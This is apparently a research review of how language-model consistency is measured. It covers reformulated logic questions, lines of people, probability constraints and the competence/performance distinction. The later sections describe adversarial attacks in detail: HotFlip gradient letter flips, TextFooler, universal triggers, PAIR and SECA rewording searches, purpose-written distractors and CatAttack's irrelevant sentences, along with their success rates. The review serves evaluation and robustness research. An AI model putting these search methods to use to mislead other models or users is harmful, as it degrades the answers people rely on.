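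| Transitivity | (p → q) ∧ (q → r) → (p → r) | Is every sparrow a bird? Does every bird have feet? Does every sparrow have feet? | If the first two are yes, so is the third |
| Probability | P(p) + P(¬p) = 1 | How likely is rain tomorrow? How likely is a day without rain? | They add up to 100% |

Ordinary English doesn't always follow these formulas, which can make a test unfair. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, a survey of the field by Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), mentions that Llama 2 70B answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?" The second question is ambiguous, because many people would answer "yes" to mean that an albatross is an organism. It's safer to ask whether a statement is true.

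Everyday generalisations can also make reasonable answers look inconsistent. Someone can say that birds fly, that a penguin is a bird and that penguins don't fly without being confused, because "birds fly" allows exceptions. Cheng and colleagues give a doubtful example of a rule that models should obey. They take "If the match is struck, it will light" to imply "If the match is struck and has been soaked in water, it will light". That follows when "if" means the arrow in the table, but most people would accept the first sentence and reject the second, and a model that correctly did the same would fail the test.

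### What a contradiction proves

Suppose a model answers 100 pairs of yes/no questions, where one question in each pair is about a claim and the other is about its denial. In 20 pairs, the model contradicts itself by giving both questions the same answer. Exactly one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, because either the claim or its denial is true, but not both. The tester therefore knows, without an answer key, that at least 20 of the 200 answers (10%) are wrong.

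The other 80 pairs could be entirely right or entirely wrong, so the model's accuracy could be anything from 10% to 90%.

The bound is weaker for larger groups of questions. If each group has k questions and a share c of the groups contain a contradiction, at least c/k of the answers are wrong, provided that no question belongs to more than one group. If groups share questions, one wrong answer can cause many contradictions. For example, if a model wrongly answers yes to "Can every bird fly?", that answer will contradict its correct answers about penguins, ostriches and kiwis.

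A contradiction also doesn't show which answer is wrong. BeliefBank, a 2021 system that Cheng and colleagues describe, deals with this by storing a model's answers and using a program to flip those that clash with the rest. Looking for every contradiction soon takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible transitivity checks grows with the cube of the number of statements.

The same reasoning applies to predictions about events that haven't happened yet. Suppose a model gives a bill a 70% chance of passing and, in a separate conversation, a 50% chance of not passing. Let π be the true probability that it passes. Whatever π is,

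|0.7 − π| + |0.5 − (1 − π)| ≥ |0.7 + 0.5 − 1| = 0.2

Suppose a model's forecasts for two election outcomes add up to 120%, though exactly one of the outcomes will happen. At least one forecast is then off by 10 percentage points or more, and a tester can tell this before the vote. If the forecasts were used as prices for tickets that pay $1 when the chosen outcome happens, someone who bought both tickets would spend $1.20 and get back $1. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) apply this idea in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Testers can also check forecasts when one event implies another. A team must reach a final to win it, so the forecast for winning must not be higher than the forecast for reaching the final.

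### From follow-up questions to the reversal curse

Early tests of consistency used follow-up questions. In *Are Red Roses Red?*, Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh (2019) wrote rules that turn a question and its answer into a new question whose answer follows from the first. One model, shown a photo, correctly answered "1" to "How many birds?" but then answered "no" to "Is there 1 bird?", "yes" to "Are there 2 birds?" and "no" to "Are there any birds?"

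The researchers checked their rules by showing people an original question and its answer, without the photo, and then asking follow-up questions. People thought they could answer 99% of the follow-ups, and 97% of their answers matched the expected ones. They attempted only 13% of unrelated questions about the same photos, so the follow-up answers did follow from the original questions and answers.

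Three models that answered questions about photos were consistent on 72.5% to 75.0% of follow-up questions. When a model had counted one bird and was then asked a question like "Are there 2 birds?", consistency fell to between 22% and 35%, although guessing would give 50%. The model with a counting component did worst. Ribeiro and colleagues note that 12.3% of the answers in the dataset contained numbers, but only 0.3% of the questions did. The models had probably learned to answer with numbers but not to handle them in questions.

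In 2020, Kassner and Schütze found that models often completed "Birds can …" and "Birds cannot …" with the same word. The following year, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues introduced ParaRel, which measures whether a model gives the same answer to paraphrases of a factual query and whether all of its answers are correct.

*BECEL* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2022) is a benchmark that covers several relations with 19 tests. The older models handled symmetry much better than negation. In one task, they had to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. When the researchers swapped the order of the sentences, the smaller version of BERT changed its answer in 7.6% of cases and the larger version of RoBERTa in 4.3%. When they reversed the meaning of one sentence, for example by inserting "not", BERT kept its answer in 90.3% of cases and RoBERTa in 84.2%. One would expect such extreme over-stability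 from models that rely on shared words.

The same two models kept their answers in only 15.9% and 5.9% of cases on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Jang and colleagues conclude that peculiarities of the training data affect consistency more than the model's design. They also tested transitivity with questions about whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Even when a model judged two linked pairs correctly, it got the implied third pair wrong about half the time, no better than random guessing.

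Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) described a different failure, which they named the reversal curse. They trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B" and found that the models did not learn "B is A". For example, a model might learn from its training text that a certain woman composed a certain opera but be unable to name the composer when asked about the opera. Like the failure to connect "Jack Back" with David Guetta, the reversal curse concerns stored facts that a model can recall when asked one way but not another. The finding doesn't show that a model would fail to reverse a fact stated in the prompt, which is a separate ability.

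### Five versions of the same question

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested newer models on 350 families of questions. Their benchmark, CRTBench, has 50 families for each of seven kinds of reasoning. Each family consists of an original question and four reformulations, and the model must answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". For example:

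- **Original:** The prompt gives the rule that rain means wet ground, adds that rain is falling, and asks whether the ground is wet. (Yes)
- **Contrapositive:** The rule becomes "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", and the rest stays the same. (Yes)
- **Double negation:** The question becomes "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" (Yes)
- **Negation:** The question becomes "Is the ground not wet?" (No)
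- **Passive:** The question becomes "Is the ground made wet?" (Yes)

One family instead applies De Morgan's laws, by which "not both" means the same as "at least one is not". Another rewrites quantifiers, words such as "all" and "some".

The table gives the main results. A model's robust correctness, which Gu and Chen call family consistency, is the share of families in which it answers all five versions correctly.

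| Model | Original question correct (%) | All five correct (%) | Contrapositive (%) | Double negation (%) | Negation (%) | Passive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high effort | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 94.0 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 92.3 | 99.0 |
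| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 96.9 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini got only 4 of the 350 original questions wrong, but it failed at least one version in 139 families. If it had been as accurate on every version as on the originals, with independent errors, it would have got all five right in about 95% of families. It did so in about 60%, so it was less accurate on the reformulated questions. But the family score can exaggerate how often the model is wrong, because one error is enough to fail a family. The percentages in the table imply that roughly 160 of its 1,400 answers to reformulated questions didn't fit its original answers, so it was right on about 90% of all the questions.

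The results by type of change are harder to interpret. Gu and Chen argue that each change isolates one logical operation, so a failure shows which operation the model can't handle. But the contrapositive version of the rain question also requires a different inference. In the original, a reader applies the rule directly. In the contrapositive, the reader has to assume that the ground is dry, conclude that it isn't raining, notice the conflict and reject the assumption. A model could identify the two rules as equivalent and still make a mistake in the extra steps.

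Some labels are also imprecise. In a family of questions about whether cats are mammals, the "contrapositive" asks whether someone who claimed that cats are not mammals would be incorrect, which is a double negation rather than a contrapositive. Still, GPT-5.4-mini made almost no errors on the passive versions, so its errors come from changes that alter the logic or add negations, not from rewording in general.

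### The answers of "cannot be determined"

High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's share of correct families from 60.3% to 85.4%, but left GPT-5.4's total unchanged at 303 of 350, because large gains on some types of question offset large losses on others. On nested negations, such as "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?", GPT-5.4 rose from 25 correct families out of 50 to 47. On questions about quantifiers, it fell from 46 out of 50 to 10.

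The conclusion depends almost entirely on how one judges those quantifier questions. With high effort, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250, and all 119 were wrong according to the answer key. It got the other 131 right, so it never answered "yes" where the key had "no", or the reverse. Gu and Chen call this overcautious hedging.

The answer key could be wrong instead. Given the statement "All the applicants in this room are lawyers", most people would say yes to the question "Is at least one applicant in this room a lawyer?" In modern formal logic the answer is undetermined, because "all" doesn't imply that there are any applicants in the room. In conversation, "Some students passed" suggests that not all did, but logically all of them may have. The prompt described the model as a "logical reasoning assistant", and a model that thinks for longer may be more likely to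 notice these differences between everyday and formal meaning. Gu and Chen audited the labels themselves, without measuring agreement between independent annotators, and print no example of a quantifier family, so other researchers can't yet judge whether the answer key is wrong.

However, a faulty answer key can't explain everything. GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 24 of the 50 original quantifier questions, 38 of the double negations, 26 of the negated questions, 26 of the quantifier rewrites and only 5 of the contrapositives. If the reformulations are equivalent, that answer is right for every version in a family or for none. But the model gave it for the double negation and not the original in at least 14 families, and for the original and not the contrapositive in at least 19, so some of its answers are wrong whichever reading is correct.

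The same counts conflict with the published percentages. Gu and Chen describe the percentage for each change as the share of families in which the model answered both the original and the changed question correctly. With 38 wrong answers to double negations, GPT-5.4 could score at most 89.1%, but they report 95.4%. The figures make sense if they count matching answers, so that two answers of "Cannot be determined" pass. The increase from 93.1% to 95.4% is then an improvement in consistency, not in correctness.

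With the quantifier families excluded, reasoning clearly helped GPT-5.4, which got all five versions right in 85.7% of families with no reasoning and 97.7% with high effort. Telling the models to think step by step changed GPT-5.4-mini's result by only 1.4 points and GPT-5.4's not at all.

### People in a line

CRTBench's questions are too short to show how consistency changes as a problem grows. Jiang and Zhai tested this with lines of 4 to 1,024 people. Each prompt lists the names and gives one sentence for each pair of neighbours, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", with both the names and the sentences in random order. It then asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. The equivalent prompt words some of the sentences the other way round ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles the names and sentences again.

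The table shows how often four of the models gave the same answer to both prompts. None of them reasoned before answering, and each figure comes from 200 pairs.

| Model | 4 people (%) | 8 people (%) | 32 people (%) | 128 people (%) | 1,024 people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 95.5 | 87.9 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 90.0 | 95.0 | 93.9 | 90.5 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.0 | 79.0 | 73.5 | 63.0 | 73.0 |
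| GPT-5-mini | 85.5 | 69.0 | 77.5 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

Qwen3.5-27B's answers to the two forms of a question agreed more often with 1,024 people than with 128, but only because it made the same mistakes on both forms. Its accuracy with 1,024 people was below 60%. At that length, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original questions correctly but got both forms right in only 56.8% of pairs. GPT-5-mini was already unreliable with eight people, and it gave conflicting answers on about a third of all pairs, partly at random.

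Reversing the links caused most of the loss in accuracy. When Jiang and Zhai only reordered the sentences, accuracy stayed at about 93% for GPT-4.1 and about 94% for GPT-5. When they reversed every link but kept the order, it fell to 84.1% and 82.4%. Qwen3.5-27B was even less consistent when links were expressed as negations. In a line without ties, "Amy is not behind Bob" means the same as "Amy is in front of Bob". The model's answers agreed on 75.2% of pairs when the second prompt reversed some of the links, but on 60.2% when it expressed those links as negations.

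#### Other words for the same order

The choice of words also affected which model scored best. When the researchers described the same lines with "left of" and "right of" instead of "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original prompts fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 81.4% to 86.2%. GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the left/right questions, although "yes" was correct for only half.

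Invented words gave mixed results. Qwen3.5-27B answered 87.1% of questions correctly when the sentences compared people by how "zorbic" they were. But when the prompt used the invented directions "vorpward" and "morpward" and explained that they are opposites, no model's answers agreed noticeably more often than expected by chance, given how often that model answered "yes". Unfamiliar words alone don't make a model fail, since "zorbic" is also invented. "More zorbic than" may be easier because it has the grammar of an ordinary comparison.

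#### A shortcut through the line

A model can answer a question about a line of 1,024 people from a single sentence, without following a chain of 1,023 steps, because the questions are always about the two ends of the line. The person at the front appears in only one sentence about neighbours, which places them ahead of someone, and the person at the back appears in only one, which places them behind someone. If the question is "Is Heather in front of Michelle?" and the only sentence about Heather is "Heather is in front of Charles", the answer is yes, and the model can ignore the other 1,022 sentences.

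Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this. A model could therefore succeed on a long line without being able to carry out a long deduction, or it may fail only because it has trouble finding one sentence among a thousand. Questions about two people in the middle of the line would remove the shortcut, because each of them is ahead of one neighbour and behind another.

A second task in the appendix is closer to real deduction. It gives a list of rules about made-up words, in the form "If a and b, then c" or "c holds whenever a and b hold", and asks whether a conclusion follows. With 4 rules, Qwen3.5-27B was right in both forms 95.5% of the time. With 32 rules, all eight models tested were within four points of guessing on the original prompts. Overall, each model's accuracy differed by less than two points between the two forms, but its answer flipped in 18.0% to 31.6% of the pairs. Some of these flips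 must be due to randomness, which the researchers didn't measure for this task.

#### GPT-5.4 with more reasoning

Reasoning before answering removed most of the errors on lines of up to 1,024 people. Jiang and Zhai also ran GPT-5.4 on lines of 2,048 people.

| Reasoning effort | Original, 4–1,024 (%) | Equivalent, 4–1,024 (%) | Same answer, 4–1,024 (%) | Original, 2,048 (%) | Equivalent, 2,048 (%) | Same answer, 2,048 (%) |
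|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 79.2 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 60.5 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 64.5 | 53.0 | 82.5 |
| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 85.0 | 61.5 | 68.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 | 67.0 |

At medium effort, answers to the original and equivalent prompts agreed 98.4% of the time on the shorter lines. Agreement was 98.8% when the researchers sent an identical prompt twice, so reversing the links had hardly any effect on the answers. However, GPT-5.4 wrote more reasoning for the equivalent prompts, averaging 2,718 tokens compared with 1,641 for the originals.

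At 2,048 people, high effort still gave 94.0% on the original prompts but only 65.0% on the equivalent ones. Length alone can't explain this gap, because both prompts describe equally long lines. But the researchers also reversed the links differently at this length. In this comparison, for lines of up to 1,024 people, they reversed an unbroken run of links at the back of the line, so in a long line the one sentence that places the person at the front almost always kept its original wording. For 2,048 people, they reversed each link with a probability of one half.

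The first arrangement is easier. When the links in the shorter lines were also chosen at random, GPT-5.4's accuracy without reasoning on the equivalent prompts fell from 82.6% to 74.9%. The near-perfect scores with high reasoning effort may therefore be partly due to an easy test.

### Constraints on probabilities

A yes/no answer doesn't show how close a model was to giving the other one. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency from the model's probabilities instead. Its framework, ModelLog, treats statements such as "dog is a valid way to continue 'A Golden Retriever is a …'" as claims, and bases each claim's probability on the probability of the next token.

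The raw probabilities are too small to use directly, because the many words that can follow a phrase share the total probability. "Airplane" is a reasonable way to complete "A computer is not an …", but a small model gave it only about 0.5%. The researchers therefore multiply each word's odds by an estimate of the number of plausible continuations.

They then calculate how likely a formula is to hold. Let a and b be the probabilities of claims p and q, treated as independent. The implication p → q fails only if p is true and q is false, so it holds with probability

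1 − a(1 − b)

If the second claim is the denial of the first, exactly one of them should be true. The probability of that is

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

A model that gives every claim a probability of one half would score 0.75 on the implication and 0.5 on the negation. Richardson and colleagues count an example as consistent if the model beats this baseline. The table gives the share of consistent examples for the smallest and largest model in each of three families. These models are pre-trained and have not yet learned to follow instructions.

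| Model | Transitivity (%) | Implication (%) | Negation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 81.0 | 79.7 | 18.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.4 | 45.2 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.7 | 68.7 | 23.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 50.0 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 76.4 | 82.8 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.4 | 64.1 | 20.9 |

The larger models did worse on transitivity and implication. In a typical example, "A Golden Retriever is a dog" should imply "A Golden Retriever is a mammal", so the second claim should be at least as probable as the first. Across such pairs, the largest Gemma model gave the specific claim a probability 0.24 higher on average than the general one, while the smallest gave it a probability 0.17 lower. Richardson and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean larger models are worse at reasoning overall.

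People write that a Golden Retriever is a dog far more often than that it is a mammal, so a model that predicts text well should give the first claim a higher probability, even though every dog is a mammal. A small model can also satisfy an implication even if it has learned nothing about the claims involved. If it gives both claims a probability of 0.1 and they are treated as independent, the implication holds with probability 0.91, because an implication is true whenever its premise is false.

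The negation test has a similar weakness. A model beats the baseline only if it puts one of the two claims above one half and the other below. If it gives "dog" a probability of 0.3 after "is a" and 0.3 after "is not a", it fails, although it hasn't endorsed both claims. This requirement differs from having the probabilities sum to one. A forecaster who gives rain and no rain a 50% chance each is coherent, but would only equal the baseline here. Until someone shows that the converted probabilities track what a model would assert, the low scores are weak evidence that it holds contradictory beliefs.

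### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Someone who fails to follow a very long sentence still knows the grammar. Jiang and Zhai apply this distinction to reasoning. They propose that a model is competent at ordering only if it answers correctly for lines of every length and in every equivalent wording, and conclude that even strong models don't meet this condition.

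By that definition, one mistake is enough to fail. No person would pass, since anyone will eventually slip when reading about 1,024 people in a line. Chomsky introduced the distinction so that such slips would not count against a speaker's knowledge, but this definition counts all of them. Jiang and Zhai accept that their test can't identify the cause of a failure. A model may misread "behind", or it may read every sentence correctly and then reason badly.

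Several results suggest that the models often have the relevant knowledge but don't apply it. GPT-5.4 handled half of the nested-negation families without reasoning and 94% with high reasoning effort. The extra effort gave it no new information about negation, so it must already have been able to work out the answers. Reasoning had a similar effect on questions about lines of up to 1,024 people.

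Jiang and Zhai also trained a simple classifier to predict the right answer from the internal state of Qwen3.5-9B, which had answered "yes" to more than 90% of the front/behind questions about lines of up to 32 people. For relations expressed in real words, the classifier scored 1.00 on the original prompts and at least 0.92 on the equivalent ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's internal state therefore contained the right answer, but a bias towards "yes" overrode it. This was no longer clear for longer lines, because at one layer the classifier's score on equivalent prompts fell from 0.98 for 16 people to 0.54 for 256.

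Other results are hard to explain as slips. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on the original prompts fell from 94.0% with four people to 75.5% with eight, which is still a small number. A slip should also be about as likely with "left" as with "in front", but GPT-4.1 lost 22 points when only those words changed. It seems to have learned to handle particular words better than the rule they share. But none of the models in these two comparisons could reason before answering, and a few hundred tokens of reasoning might have removed the differences.

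The best evidence of a gap in competence would be an error that remains however much a model reasons. The closest result is GPT-5.4's 65.0% on the equivalent prompts for 2,048 people. It wrote more than 16,000 tokens of reasoning on average, and the researchers saw no sign that it ran out of room. But one would also expect a competent reasoner to make mistakes when tracking two thousand links. Testing models at high effort on short lines with randomly reversed links would give better evidence, but Jiang and Zhai didn't do this.

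## What happens when the change is chosen to make the model fail?

An adversarial test tries many changes to a question and keeps one that produces a wrong answer. This search can make a model fail on many questions that it answers correctly in their usual form. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) found rewordings that misled GPT-5 models on 10% to 70% of such questions, depending on the model and dataset.

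### The search problem

Let x be a question with the correct answer y, and let f(x) be the model's answer. Let A(x) be the set of permitted changes, such as every version of x with up to three altered letters, or every rewording with the same meaning. The adversary has to find an

x′ ∈ A(x) such that f(x′) ≠ y

The test is fair only if y is still the correct answer for every input in A(x). If A(x) includes an input with a different correct answer, the search will tend to find it.

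An average-case test instead draws x′ at random from A(x) and measures how often the model is wrong. The two kinds of test can give very different results for the same model. Suppose a question has 20 variants and the model has an independent 2% chance of failing each one. It gets all 20 right with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so it fails at least one about 33% of the time. With 100 variants, it fails at least one about 87% of the time.

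Randomness in the model's answers can produce the same figures. If a model has a 2% chance of error every time it answers, asking it the unchanged question 20 times will also produce at least one error in 33% of cases. A fair baseline therefore repeats the original question as many times as the search tried changed versions.

Most studies report how often the search succeeds on questions the model first answered correctly, so they count only answers that go from right to wrong. An adversary who can choose a different change for each question lowers robust correctness, while one who must apply the same change to every question can lower only the worst-case accuracy.

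### How the classic methods search

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used a model's own gradients to choose which letters to change. A model's loss J is high when it gives the correct answer a low probability, and the gradient gives the rate at which J would rise or fall with each input value. In the models that HotFlip attacks, each character is a list with a 1 for the letter that is present and a 0 for every other letter. Replacing a with b turns one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

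∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

A single gradient calculation gives this estimate for every possible replacement at every position. Testing each replacement separately in a 200-character text, with an alphabet of 70 symbols, would take nearly 14,000 runs of the model. To change several letters, HotFlip keeps the most promising partial solutions and extends each one.

Ebrahimi and colleagues used their HotFlip attack on a classifier that sorted news items into four topics. In one item, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's answer from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95%. When allowed to change up to 10% of the characters, HotFlip fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the items, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong answer. Random letter changes were much less effective. The changes hardly affected human readers, whose median accuracy in labelling the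 items was 87.5% on unaltered text and 85.7% on altered text.

Fooling a model by changing whole words was much harder. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes the correct answer, so the researchers allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech. With one or two replacements, HotFlip then fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 reviews, about 2% of those the classifier had originally labelled correctly. This was a different classifier and task, but the low figure suggests the success rate depends heavily on which changes A(x) permits.

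TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2020, attacks a model without needing its gradients. It removes each word in turn and records how much the probability of the correct label falls. It then replaces words with similar ones, starting with the most influential, until the predicted label changes. Many of these substitutions also alter the meaning of the text.

In 2019, Wallace and colleagues looked for short texts, called universal triggers, that cause errors on many different inputs. Their search resembles HotFlip's but combines the gradients from many texts to select tokens that cause errors across all of them. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020), these triggers could push sentiment classifiers towards a chosen label and reading-comprehension models towards a chosen answer.

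| Method | What it changes | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Letters or words in one text | The model's parameters, to calculate gradients |
| TextFooler | Words in one text, most influential first | The probability of each label |
| Universal triggers | Adds the same few tokens to every text | The model's parameters during the search, but only the ability to send text afterwards |
| Rewriting by another language model | The whole question | The model's replies |

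### Rewordings that mislead newer models

Sharma and colleagues tested models that answer a question q from a passage c. They used several kinds of search to find a rewording q′ of the question that maximises the expected value of H(q′, c, answer), a score for how poorly the passage supports the answer. The passage itself could not be changed. A language model checked each rewording and accepted it only if the new and original questions implied each other.

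For commercial models, the researchers used two methods that need only the model's replies. In PAIR, one language model proposes a rewording, the target answers, a judge scores the answer, and the first model uses the score to propose another rewording. SECA generates several rewordings in each round, discards those that fail the check for meaning, and keeps the one that leads to the worst answer. The table shows SECA's success rates on three datasets, with 100 examples from each.

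| Model | Finance documents (%) | General topics (%) | Deliberately false passages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16.0 | 14.0 | 46.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 25.0 | 22.0 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.0 | 24.0 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5-chat | 16.3 | 10.0 | 56.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 51.1 | 40.0 | 57.1 |

The last column includes the highest figure, but it is harder to interpret than the results on general topics. The passages in that dataset contradict common knowledge, and the model is supposed to follow them anyway, so the search succeeds if a rewording leads the model to give the answer that is true in the real world. On general topics, all five models answered every original question faithfully, and SECA still found a misleading rewording for 10% to 40% of the questions.

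In about 23% of the successful attacks, the model refused, hedged or claimed that it lacked information instead of making a false statement. The model drew an invalid conclusion from the passage in 29% of SECA's successful attacks and 36% of PAIR's.

Attacks with greater access to a model were not always more effective. On five small open-weight models, a method that used gradients to replace individual words succeeded in 0% to 27% of cases, while a version of SECA that used only the models' output probabilities succeeded in 15% to 61%. SECA rewrites the whole question, which gives the search many more ways to express it than replacing one word at a time. Even adding one to three tokens after an unchanged question succeeded in up to 82% of cases.

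Some of these successes may be errors by the judge. A search that tries many rewordings gives the judge many chances to accept an invalid one. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of invalid rewordings, a search that tries 20 invalid ones has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted. Sharma and colleagues had two people check 150 examples. The two people's agreement with the judge, corrected for chance, was 0.68 and 0.64 on whether the meaning was the same, and 0.80 and 0.86 on whether the answer was faithful.

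The main results also include no comparison with random rewordings or repeated runs of the original question. The researchers set each model to choose its most likely next token, which reduces randomness but doesn't always remove it. It is therefore hard to say how many of the failures would have appeared without a deliberate search.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports an even larger loss. Four commercial models correctly answered 88% to 96% of ordinary multiple-choice questions about recent news. On adversarial versions written by Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%. Guessing among the six options would score about 17%. These scores measure robustness only if the altered questions kept their original answers. Otherwise, a model could lose marks for noticing that a question had a different answer or rested on a false claim.

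### Irrelevant text

An adversary can also leave the question unchanged and add a distracting sentence to the passage. In 2017, Jia and Liang tested reading comprehension models by adding a sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. For example, if a passage gives the year a bridge opened, the added sentence might give the year a nearby tunnel opened. A model that relies on matching words may choose the wrong year. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that the added sentences lowered people's accuracy only slightly.

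Shi and colleagues extended the idea to school mathematics in 2023. In an example from *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is now 24. The altered problem adds that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. This doesn't affect Jessica's age, but a model that had solved the original problem got the altered one wrong. Also in 2023, Yoran and colleagues found that irrelevant retrieved passages can mislead models when they answer questions, according to *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026).

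Newer models still lose accuracy to such additions. *DAGGER* (2026) tests models on mathematics problems in Bengali. Among standard models, Qwen 2.5 3B lost the most, falling 40.7 points from 53.7% to 13.0%. Reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points. The most harmful distractors gave quantities for people or things related to the one in the question, as in the example about Claire's father. A model can't reject these by topic, so it has to work out which quantities the question depends on.

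#### Random and purpose-written distractors

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, compared distractors unrelated to a question with ones that a language model wrote for it. They added a random document, a random chat history or a purpose-written distractor to each question in 11 datasets. They did not search for the text that lowered a particular model's score the most. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on five of the datasets.

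| Task | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Purpose-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Combining facts from several documents (MultihopRAG) | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| Questions that invite stereotypes (BBQ) | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| Customer service with software tools (TauBench retail) | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |

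In mathematics, a purpose-written distractor did no more harm than random text, but it cut the score by more than half on MultihopRAG, where the model has to decide which documents to believe. Lee and colleagues removed distractors that helped to solve a problem, but a convincing false document can make a problem unreasonably hard. If it contradicts the real evidence and nothing shows which source is reliable, a careful reader could also choose the wrong answer.

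The headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, exaggerates the typical loss. It comes from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose average score fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with purpose-written distractors. That average is a harmonic mean, which one very low score can pull down sharply, and the model's score on the retail task fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary mean of the same 11 scores fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported drop is 38%, but its ordinary mean fell by 29%.

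#### A sentence about cats

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, searched for sentences that would mislead reasoning models on any mathematics problem. Their method, CatAttack, works as follows:

1. GPT-4o adds text before or after a problem without changing the problem itself.
2. DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model without extended reasoning, tries to solve it.
3. A judge compares the result with the correct answer. If V3 was right, GPT-4o tries again, up to 20 times.
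4. The researchers test the successful additions on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the same family.

They chose three additions that didn't depend on a problem's content. One was general advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, and another was "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." The third was a false hint, such as "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" Unlike the other two, the hint could reasonably be taken as information about the answer.

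Rajeev and colleagues then added each sentence to 225 problems. In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, they report that the sentences tripled R1's error rate, from 1.5% to 4.5%. For a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, the rate rose from 2.8% to 8.0%.

However, the higher figures count a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, so the model had three chances to fail instead of one. If a model errs on 1.5% of attempts and its errors are independent, it will fail at least once in three tries at an unchanged problem 4.4% of the time. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives 8.2%. The reported increases are therefore about what chance alone could produce. But if the errors fall mostly on the same few hard problems, three tries at the unchanged problem would produce fewer failures than this, so the sentences may have had some real effect.

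Single sentences give a fairer comparison. They multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0, and the smaller model's by 1.9, 1.2 and 1.2. An error rate of 1.5% is only three or four of the 225 problems, so there is little evidence even for a doubling. According to the paper's abstract, the sentence about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but none of these figures is above 2.0.

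Individual answers show more clearly that a hint can affect R1's reasoning. In one geometry problem, R1 correctly found a length of 61. With the hint about 175 added, it reached contradictions, wrote that the problem suggested an answer around 175, and gave 175.

#### Longer answers

The hint also increased the length of R1's response to the geometry problem from 2,346 tokens to 16,420. Longer responses take more time and cost more to produce, even when the answer is correct. The table shows how often the added sentences made a response exceed a given multiple of its original length.

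| Length of response | o1 (%) | o3-mini (%) | DeepSeek R1 (%) | Smaller model trained on R1's outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1.5 times the original | 26.4 | 16.8 | 28.0 | 42.2 |
| Over 2 times the original | 9.9 | 6.0 | 16.2 | 32.5 |
| Over 4 times the original | 1.3 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 15.3 |

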